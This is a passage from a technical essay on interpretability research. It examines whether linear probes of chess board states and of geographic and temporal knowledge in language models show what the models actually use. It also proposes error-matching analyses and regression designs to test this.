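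Balogh and Jelasity infer only a weak causal link between the decoded board and the network's moves. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that decoded boards "have no causal role in next token prediction in most of the models".

But the win rates include games in which the network wrongly declared the game over. When Balogh and Jelasity count illegal moves separately, the result reverses. The attack on the probe caused an illegal move in 13.4% of games against the same network, compared with 9.3% for random moves. It caused illegal moves more often than random moves did in 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. These separate figures need some caution because the two kinds of failure don't add up to the total. For random moves, they account for 25.7% of games, but the total is 67.3%. The rest may be outputs that aren't moves at all, which the researchers list as another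 kind of error.

The win rates also don't account for game length. Against the same network, games averaged about 44 moves under the attack on the probe and 107 under random moves, not counting the opening. Dividing the win rates by these lengths gives about 1.2 failures per 100 moves for the attack and 0.6 for random moves. The attack has the higher rate in all 12 networks trained on random games, though the difference is sometimes small.

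Balogh and Jelasity also found that many of the networks suddenly became unreliable in games longer than 150 moves, a length that no training game exceeded. An opponent can therefore win by prolonging the game, and such a win is not evidence about how the network represents the board.

Even if the attack had clearly failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, because an opponent that searches for positions with high probe loss will find the probe's own weaknesses as well as any false boards in the network. If the probe's weaknesses are easier to find, most of the errors the opponent produces will be unrelated to the network's moves.

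### Gradients at right angles

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of two losses at the last layer, one measuring the probe's errors about the board and the other measuring the network's errors in predicting moves. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's activity would increase a loss fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine over 10,000 games was between 0.000 and 0.034 in all 24 networks. The researchers conclude that the two tasks use independent parts of the network's activity.

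As in the date study, chance alone predicts nearly perpendicular directions. For random directions in d dimensions, the average size of the cosine, ignoring its sign, is about

√(2 / (πd))

With 512 coordinates this gives 0.035, which Cao and colleagues report for Othello-GPT, and with 768 it gives 0.029. A cosine of 0.03 on a single position is therefore unremarkable. The chess study, however, averages signed cosines over 10,000 games, and for random directions the positive and negative values would almost cancel out. The average was at least 0.008 in 21 of the 24 networks, so the gradients may be slightly more aligned than chance predicts, which is the opposite of what independence would require.

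The two gradients could also be perpendicular in a network that uses the board perfectly. In a random game, every legal move is equally likely to come next. If the network predicts this, the gradient of its loss depends on which legal move came next, and the board contains no information about that. The angle also doesn't determine whether the errors match, because under the correlation formula, two perpendicular directions can have strongly correlated errors.

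### Illegal moves on the decoded board

The study's most relevant measurement for matching errors is the share of illegal moves that would have been legal on the decoded board. This is a content match rate for whole boards. Balogh and Jelasity report it for the games in which the opponent attacked the probe. The table gives their figures for the 12 networks trained to predict the next move, along with the probes' accuracy on ordinary test games:

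| Training games | Squares read correctly, probe fitted afterwards | Illegal moves legal on that decoded board | Squares read correctly, joint probe | Illegal moves legal on that decoded board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 38.6% | 98.3% | 36.5% |
| 2 million random | 91.8% | 27.9% | 99.96% | 10.7% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 14.4% | 100.0% | 5.1% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 90.1% | 30.5% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
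| 8 million Stockfish | 96.4% | 18.1% | 99.99% | 3.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 97.0% | 19.3% | 100.0% | 2.3% |

The paper describes these shares in two opposite ways. The caption describes them as the share of illegal moves that are *legal* on the decoded board, while the main text describes them as the share that are also *illegal* there. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the low shares that the illegal moves did not come from a misled probe, which fits only the caption's description. The accuracy of the joint probes also supports the caption, because if a decoded board is nearly always right, an illegal move should nearly always be illegal on it.

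That also means the low shares are partly a result of the probes' accuracy. A decoded board with no errors can't make an illegal move legal, so the share has to fall as the probe improves. Among the probes fitted afterwards, it falls from 38.6% for the least accurate to between 14% and 19% for the three most accurate.

A low share from an accurate probe is still evidence about what causes the network's errors. If the probe reads the right board when the network makes an illegal move, a false board at that layer probably did not cause the move, unless the probe has learned to correct the network's errors. The probes could have learned this, because the researchers trained them on the true board without excluding positions that the network gets wrong. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that probes for what the network encodes would be more useful than probes for the truth.

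Some of the shares are based on very few moves. Each game stops at the first failure, and the attack on the probe made the Lichess network with the joint probe fail in fewer than 50 of 1,000 games. The 2.3% share therefore appears to be one move out of 43 or 44, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 12%.

The larger shares are hard to judge without a chance baseline. For the network trained on 500,000 random games, the probe fitted afterwards misreads about 10 of the 64 squares on an ordinary board. With so many errors, an illegal move will often become legal by chance, which alone may explain the 38.6% share. The joint probe for the same training data misreads only about one square per board, yet its share is almost as high, at 36.5%. A single error placed at random would hit any given square one time in 64. Since a handful of squares usually decide whether a move is legal, chance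 might produce a share of around 5% or 10%.

The highest share in the study, 57.5%, also comes from an accurate joint probe, which read 98.5% of squares correctly in a network trained on the Millionbase games to predict all legal moves. These shares would be unlikely if the decoded board had no connection to the network's moves. They could still be misleading, because the opponent chose positions where the probe did badly, and the probe may have misread many more squares there than on ordinary boards. The networks trained on less data look like the best place to search for false boards, rather than evidence against them.

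### The last layer may be too late

The probes' position in the network is another problem. Karvonen tested his edit at one layer at a time in the 8-layer network. At the fifth layer, 85.5% of the resulting moves were legal on the board without the piece. At the last layer, only 42.5% were, about the same as the 41.0% without an edit. By then the network has presumably used the board to choose its moves, and only a single linear step to the output remains, which is too simple to work out the legal moves from a board.

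A network can therefore depend heavily on the board representation in its middle layers and hardly at all on the one in its last layer. Balogh and Jelasity's results for joint probes fit this well. With 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the share of legal moves on ordinary test games stayed at about 99.9%. If the network completes the board for the probe only after choosing its move, the extra accuracy can't improve that move.

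Balogh and Jelasity may also have made their probes worse by labeling pieces as black or white. Nanda and colleagues had found that a linear probe classifies Othello discs far more accurately as "mine" or "yours". On the Lichess games, the probe fitted afterwards misclassified about 3% of squares, while Karvonen's misclassified 0.4% to 0.9%. The networks differ in design, so the labels may not be the only reason for the gap.

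The edits are better evidence than the attack about whether a network uses its board, because they change the board directly without changing the recorded moves. Karvonen's networks and Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess networks also learned from the same collection of games, so it would be surprising if the board affected the moves in one group but not the other. The more likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different layers.

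However, the edits don't show that false boards cause the illegal moves networks make on their own. Balogh and Jelasity sorted these moves by type. In every network, two of the most common types were moving a piece that can't move, for instance because it is blocked, and a mixed group that includes jumping over pieces and castling illegally. Either type could come from a false board or from failing to apply the rules to a correct one. Only moving a piece from an empty square, or moving the opponent's piece, clearly suggests a false board. A network could therefore use its board on every move and still make most of its illegal moves for other reasons.

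### An analysis that could settle it

A researcher could separate these explanations without any attack. Balogh and Jelasity tested each network on 10,000 ordinary games. For the network trained to predict the next move on 10 million random games, 0.14% of moves were illegal. At about 97 moves per game, that is roughly 1,350 illegal moves, far more than the attack on the probe produced. They have published their networks, data and code.

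She would use only positions where the network's move was legal to train new probes with the "mine" and "yours" labels and to choose a layer. Then, for each illegal move the network made in games held out of training, she would check whether that move is legal on the board the probe decodes.

The chance baseline should come from similar positions. Suppose the network moves from e7 to e5 on move 60 when e7 is empty. A researcher would collect other positions around move 60 in which e7 is empty, so the same move would be illegal for the same reason, but the network played something legal. If a poor probe causes the matches, the decoded board should be about as likely to allow e7 to e5 in these positions as in the one where the network played it.

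Suppose 14% of the 1,350 illegal moves are legal on the decoded board. If the baseline is 13%, nearly all the matches are due to chance. If the baseline is 1%, there are about 175 more matches than expected by chance, which is hard to explain unless the network and the probe share the same false board. A researcher should report the result for each type of illegal move, because a probe that favors "empty" will more easily match moves through a blocking piece than moves of a piece that isn't there.

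The positions where the network errs may still be harder in ways that move number doesn't capture. A classifier that predicts the board from the list of moves alone would help as a text-only control.

In the last step, she would apply the two-part test of causation to the board at the middle layers. She would correct the false contents in positions with a content match, and write false contents into positions that the network gets right.

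If the matches exceed the baseline and both edits work, false boards cause at least some of the network's illegal moves. If the matches don't exceed the baseline but writing false contents into the board still produces the predicted moves, the network uses its board and its illegal moves have another cause. Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion would be right for these networks only if the matches didn't exceed the baseline and the edits failed at every layer.

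## Places and dates

An illegal chess move is compatible with many false boards, but when a language model gives a town's coordinates or the year someone died, its answer is a specific value. A researcher can therefore compare the size and direction of the model's error with those of the probe's. The comparison is difficult because probes read places and dates much less accurately than they read boards, and because both the probe and the model tend to err toward the middle of the map or the period.

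### Errors as arrows

An error in a date is a positive or negative number of years. An error in a place is an arrow from the true position to the wrong one. Suppose a town lies at 50° north, and a probe places it 1° too far north and 2° too far east. A degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere, but a degree of longitude is 111 km times the cosine of the latitude, or about 71 km here. The probe's error is therefore about 111 km north and 143 km east.

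For each town i, let eᵢ be the probe's arrow and dᵢ the arrow for the model's answer, each written as a distance east and a distance north. After subtracting the average arrow from each set, the researcher calculates

r = Σ eᵢ · dᵢ / √(Σ‖eᵢ‖² × Σ‖dᵢ‖²)

The dot product eᵢ · dᵢ is the product of the two eastward distances plus the product of the two northward distances. Like an ordinary correlation, r is 1 if the arrows always point the same way and their lengths keep a constant ratio, and near 0 if they are unrelated. A few huge errors can dominate r, so she should also count how often the two arrows point within 45 degrees of each other. Unrelated arrows would do so about a quarter of the time.

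A model's answers also vary at random, but the researcher can average this out by asking repeatedly. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) describes such a test on a single place. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were on average 316 m too far north and 2–3 m too far east, with standard deviations of 18.5 m in latitude and 15 m in longitude. A false internal position could explain the average error. But 316 m is far too small for the probes described below to detect, so the researcher needs places that the model misplaces by hundreds of kilometers.

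She can also ask about two places at once, such as how far apart they are. Distance is not a linear function of coordinates, so she should calculate it from the two decoded positions instead of training a probe to read it. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), linear probes could read the coordinates of single places, but a linear probe given the activity for two places predicted the distance between them poorly (R² of 0.20).

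### Probes for six kinds of places and dates

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark collected names of places and datable things, ran each name through the language model Llama-2, and saved the activity at the name's last token. They then fitted a *ridge regression* at each layer. If each row of A is the saved activity for one name, and each row of Y is the true coordinates or date, the probe's weights are

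Ŵ = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

The number λ sets the penalty on large weights. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Small nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones.

A probe could score well even if the model encoded only which country each place is in. During training, the probe could learn each country's average position and return it for every place there. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark refitted the probe without one country, then without another, and so on. For the other datasets they left out one state, borough, century, decade or year at a time. They measured the *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the true position than the prediction for the place itself. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

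| Dataset | Names | R² | Proximity error, ordinary split | Proximity error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
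| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For world places, the error more than doubled when the probe was trained without any places from the country being tested. For New York City, the error was close to what guessing would give, while for dates it hardly increased. The probe generally put a missing country in the right direction from the center of the training data, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark read this as weak evidence that the model encodes relative positions and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

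This weakness is a problem when comparing errors, because the probe should train only on items that the model gets right. If the model gets almost nothing right in some country, the probe will have almost no training places there and will misplace that country's towns for reasons unrelated to the model. The researcher can loosen her definition of a right answer, say to anything within 100 km, until every country has enough training places.

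A probe with a high R² can also make large errors. Its root-mean-square error is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true values, and this factor is about 0.41 for the historical figures. Gurnee and Tegmark kept at most 350 people per decade, so the years of death have a standard deviation of at least 310 years. The probe's root-mean-square error is therefore at least 125 years, although a few badly misdated ancient figures may account for much of it. For songs, films and books spread evenly from 1950 to 2020, the same calculation gives an error of about 7 years.

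Two experiments suggest that a model's outputs can depend on the times and places it encodes. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked release dates. They had the model complete a sentence saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19…", and fixing the neuron at different values changed the predicted decade for each of the three works. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports altering GPT-Neo's internal state for the name "Tokyo" until a linear probe read the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The predicted country shifted from Asia to South America. Like the experiments that edited game boards, neither of these explains the errors a model makes without interference.

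### How much the letters of a name reveal

Part of a probe's score may come from the wording of the names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well the letters alone predict the same places and dates. He counted the sequences of two to four characters in each name and trained several decoders on the counts, using Gurnee and Tegmark's own division into training and test names. He then calculated how much of the remaining variation the probe explains:

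(R² of probe − R² from letters) / (1 − R² from letters)

For world places and the largest model, this is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%.

| Dataset | R² from letters (95% interval) | Probe R², 7 billion parameters | Probe R², 70 billion | Share of the rest explained, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
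| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

The New York City result is the most damaging. The largest model's score lies within the interval for letters alone, and the smallest model's score lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model improved most there, and suggested that big enough models might form detailed maps of single cities. But Garg points out that many of the names contain a borough or a number, so a larger model may simply make better use of these cues.

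The dates differ widely. The name of one historical figure, Blanche of Castile, already suggests a medieval noble, and one headline's mention of "socially distanced" pilgrims almost fixes the year as 2020. Song and film titles reveal much less. Garg suggests another possible reason for their low figure. No creator appears in both the training and the test data, so a decoder can't reuse what it has learned about a band's name.

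Garg notes that a stronger decoder could get more information out of the letters, which would lower the shares in the last column. But he also assumes a perfect score is possible, and if it isn't, the shares are too low. Neither problem affects the New York comparison much, because the probe and the letters do about equally well there.

These scores don't show whether the probe's *errors* come from the names. To find out, the researcher has to compare the letter decoder's signed error for each item, nᵢ, with the model's signed error for that item, as with any text-only control.

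### How models misplace cities

The comparison also needs a model that makes large errors, and models often make them when naming cities from coordinates. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested 14 language models on this task, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without letting them use tools or write out their reasoning. Depending on the model, answers had the right country 59–97% of the time, the right province or state 26–73%, and the right city 1–23%. When the city was wrong, the country was right in 80.4% of cases. Accuracy on cities averaged 14.7% in North America and 2.6% in South Asia, so a probe's training set would include few South Asian places if it contained only right answers.

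This task runs in the opposite direction from a probe, which takes a name and returns coordinates. Truong and colleagues also ran a test closer to what the researcher needs, in which they gave each model a city's name and one of its coordinates and asked for the other. On average, only 8.3% of answers were within 0.1° of the correct value (about 11 km for latitude), and the best model reached 12.4%. They conclude that the models encode coarse geography and haven't memorized a database of coordinates.

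Some of the failures may instead come from confusion between places that share a name. One question asks for the longitude of a San Diego at latitude 10.3°, which can't be the one in California. In another task, a model took "Rye" to mean the English town when the question concerned Rye in Australia. Such a mistake can produce a very close match between the errors, because the probe and the model's answer may give the same location, thousands of kilometers from the one recorded as correct. The probe has then read the model correctly, but the model has identified the wrong town instead of misplacing the right one. The researcher should name the country in each question and count any remaining cases of mistaken places separately.

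According to Truong and colleagues, models wrongly placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States. If a probe also decodes a higher latitude for Toronto, the model may encode false positions for the two cities. If the probe decodes the right order, the model more likely used a crude rule about countries. But the cities differ by less than 2 degrees of latitude. If the latitudes in the world dataset have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, its probe is typically off by more than 7 degrees, so telling these explanations apart would require a much more precise probe.

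### Two pulls toward the middle

When a model's activity only partly determines a value, a probe that minimizes squared error gives answers between the true value and the average. The ridge penalty contributes to this pull toward the average, which would occur even without a penalty. A well-tuned probe's decoded values keep, on average, a fraction R² of their true distance from the average. With an R² of 0.835, the probe dates the death of someone who died 400 years before the average about 66 years too late. For New York City, where R² is 0.359, it moves places, on average, nearly two-thirds of the way to the center.

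The pull can be toward the center of a region instead of the center of the whole map. If the activity identifies a town's country but contains little information about where in that country it is, the best prediction is close to the average position of that country's towns. A single straight line fitted to the whole world won't remove this effect, so the researcher has to fit one for each region.

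Truong and colleagues report that when models answer wrongly, they often default to a prominent city in the right country or region. If that city is near the middle of the country, the probe and the model will both err toward the middle, so their errors will point in the same direction even if the model encodes nothing about the particular town.

Consider three towns in an invented region. Easton lies 200 km east of the regional center, Southam 150 km south and Weston 100 km west. Over many other towns in the region, the probe's readings are on average 40% of the way from the true position to the center, and the model's answers are 50% of the way. The researcher subtracts these average pulls from the errors:

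| Town | Probe's error | Model's error | Angle between them | Probe's error without the pull | Model's error without the pull | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 80 km west, 10 km north | 100 km west, 20 km south | 18° | 10 km north | 20 km south | 180° |
| Southam | 60 km north, 10 km east | 95 km north | 9° | 10 km east | 20 km north | 90° |
| Weston | 40 km east, 60 km north | 50 km east, 70 km north | 2° | 60 km north | 70 km north | 0° |

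Before the pull toward the center is subtracted, the probe's errors look close to the model's for all three towns. For Southam, a 40% pull accounts for 60 km of the probe's northward error, and a 50% pull accounts for 75 km of the model's. The remaining errors for Southam and Easton are small and unrelated. Only Weston's errors still match, because no pull toward the center could move it 60 or 70 km north.

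The pull toward a country's average position and the pull toward its best-known city are easier to separate when that city is far from the middle of the country, as Istanbul is in Turkey. If the model encodes only that a town is Turkish, the probe should return a position near the average of the Turkish towns in its training data, while the model may answer with Istanbul's coordinates. If the model encodes the town as being in Istanbul, the probe and the model should both give Istanbul's position.

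### A well-known year

A model could fall back on a famous or round year in the same way, although a short search found no published measurement of this. Suppose a model often answers 1918 when asked when three minor politicians died. The average date in the probe's training data is also 1918, and the probe's readings are typically 25% of the way from the true date to 1918.

| True year of death | Probe's reading | Model's answer | Probe's error without the pull |
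|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 1901 (+3) | 1918 (+20) | −2 |
| 1938 | 1935 (−3) | 1918 (−20) | +2 |
| 1910 | 1922 (+12) | 1921 (+11) | +10 |

The probe and the model err in the same direction on all three items. The probe's pull and the model's fallback fully explain this for the first two, but not for the third. Both dates there lie beyond 1918, and a pull toward 1918 can't move a date past that year.

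Subtracting an average pull from the model's answers, as in the towns example, would be a mistake here. Suppose the model answers 1918 for every obscure person and is right about everyone else, with half the people in each group. Its average pull toward 1918 is 50%. For people who died in 1898, subtracting that leaves an error of +10 years for the obscure and −10 for the well known. If the probe moves obscure people's dates 40% of the way to 1918 and well-known people's 10%, subtracting its average of 25% leaves +3 and −3. The model's and probe's remaining errors are then correlated, even though the model encodes no false date for anyone.

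To avoid this, she should estimate the probe's pull separately for obscure and well-known people, and set aside every answer that exactly matches the fallback year. Some of those answers may still come from a false date that the model encodes. She can look for these by checking whether split-half probes both give a date close to 1918, even for people who died long before or after it. She should take the same precaution with towns when the model answers with a capital's exact coordinates.

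### The missing comparison

*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* contains nearly all the parts of an item-by-item comparison for places. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. They tested several ways of giving the models a location, including coordinates written as text and a continuous numerical code that represents nearby points similarly.

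They reversed the task to see what the models encoded. They gave a model a description, asked for its coordinates, and began the model's answer with the description and the words "is at". They saved the model's activity at that point and trained small neural networks to predict the true coordinates from it. The study reports the average error of these probes for each layer. Separately, it scores the models' descriptions by how closely they resemble the text of real listings and averages those scores over locations. Neither average shows whether the probe and the model are wrong about the same places.

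The study compares averages across methods. Models that received the continuous code often had lower probe errors and usually described unfamiliar areas slightly better. In Los Angeles, one model's similarity score was 0.545 with the continuous code and 0.542 with written coordinates. Like comparisons across networks, these averages don't establish that a probe's errors match any one model's own errors item by item.

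If Chu and colleagues had let the models finish the sentence, they could have compared the stated coordinates with the decoded ones, but two problems would remain. First, many descriptions, such as "near restaurants", fit locations all over a city and have no single true position. Second, the saved activity comes immediately before the answer, so a probe in a late layer may read the coordinates the model is about to give. The probes were usually most accurate near the last layer.

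A short search of preprints found no study that matches a probe's errors with a model's answers item by item for places or dates. Wang and colleagues made a comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, but only for segments of thousands of items.

### A study that would supply it

Songs, films and books are the best place to start. Their titles contain little information about their dates, the probe predicts their release years to within about 7 years, and the model can give a year in a short answer. The researcher would keep works whose release year matches in two independent sources. She would put all of a creator's works in either the training set or the test set, and choose an open model weak enough to misdate many works by ten years or more.

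For each work, she would ask for the year in several wordings and average the answers. The probe should read the activity at the last token of the title, before the model begins to answer. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar setup for places, with the question "Where is X in the world?" and a probe on the last token of the name. The readings would come from split-half probes trained only on works that the model dates to within a year.

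The probe is much noisier than the answers, so it is better to predict the probe's error from the model's than the reverse. Random error in the outcome of a regression makes the slope less certain but doesn't shrink it. Over the works that the model misdates, leaving out answers on a fallback year, she would fit

eᵢ = β₀ + β₁dᵢ + β₂tᵢ + β₃nᵢ + β₄mᵢ + β₅pᵢ

Here eᵢ is the probe's error, dᵢ the model's error, tᵢ the true year, nᵢ the letter decoder's error, mᵢ the error of an unrelated model and pᵢ the work's popularity. Including the true year removes the pull toward the average, and the last three terms control for clues in the name, shared training data and obscurity, respectively.

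If every wrong answer comes from a false date that the model encodes, the probe should recover that date, but with its distance from the average multiplied by R². With an R² of 0.885, β₁ should then be about 0.89. If only a third of the errors come from false dates, and these are about as large as the rest, β₁ should be about 0.30. The slope therefore gives a rough estimate of the share of the model's errors that false dates can explain. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 years and the probe's own noise has one of 7, 500 misdated works would be enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.06.

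| Hypothesis | Expected β₁ | Other expected results |
|---|---|---|
| The model encodes false dates and uses them | About 0.89 | Split-half probes repeat the same errors |
| The probe is poor | About 0 | The probe errs as much on works that the model dates correctly |
| The model encodes the right dates, and the answers go wrong later | About 0 | On misdated works, the probe's readings are close to the true dates |
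| The model encodes no date | Positive at first, about 0 after removing the pull and the fallback years | Answers pile up on a few years, and the probe's readings stay near the average |
| The probe and the model both follow the name | Falls sharply when nᵢ enters the regression | The letter decoder's errors match the answers about as well as the probe's do |

Because an unrelated model is a strict baseline, she should report the slope with and without mᵢ. A high slope would not show that the answer depends on the date the probe reads, since in the calendar-duration study the model's answers didn't seem to depend on the dates its probe decoded. To test this, she would write other years into the state at the title and check whether the answers change to match.

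For places, the same design would use the eastward and northward errors together. She would fit the pull separately for each country, name the country in every question, and choose countries whose best-known city is far from the center. World probes are so imprecise that she should start with towns the model misplaces by several hundred kilometers.
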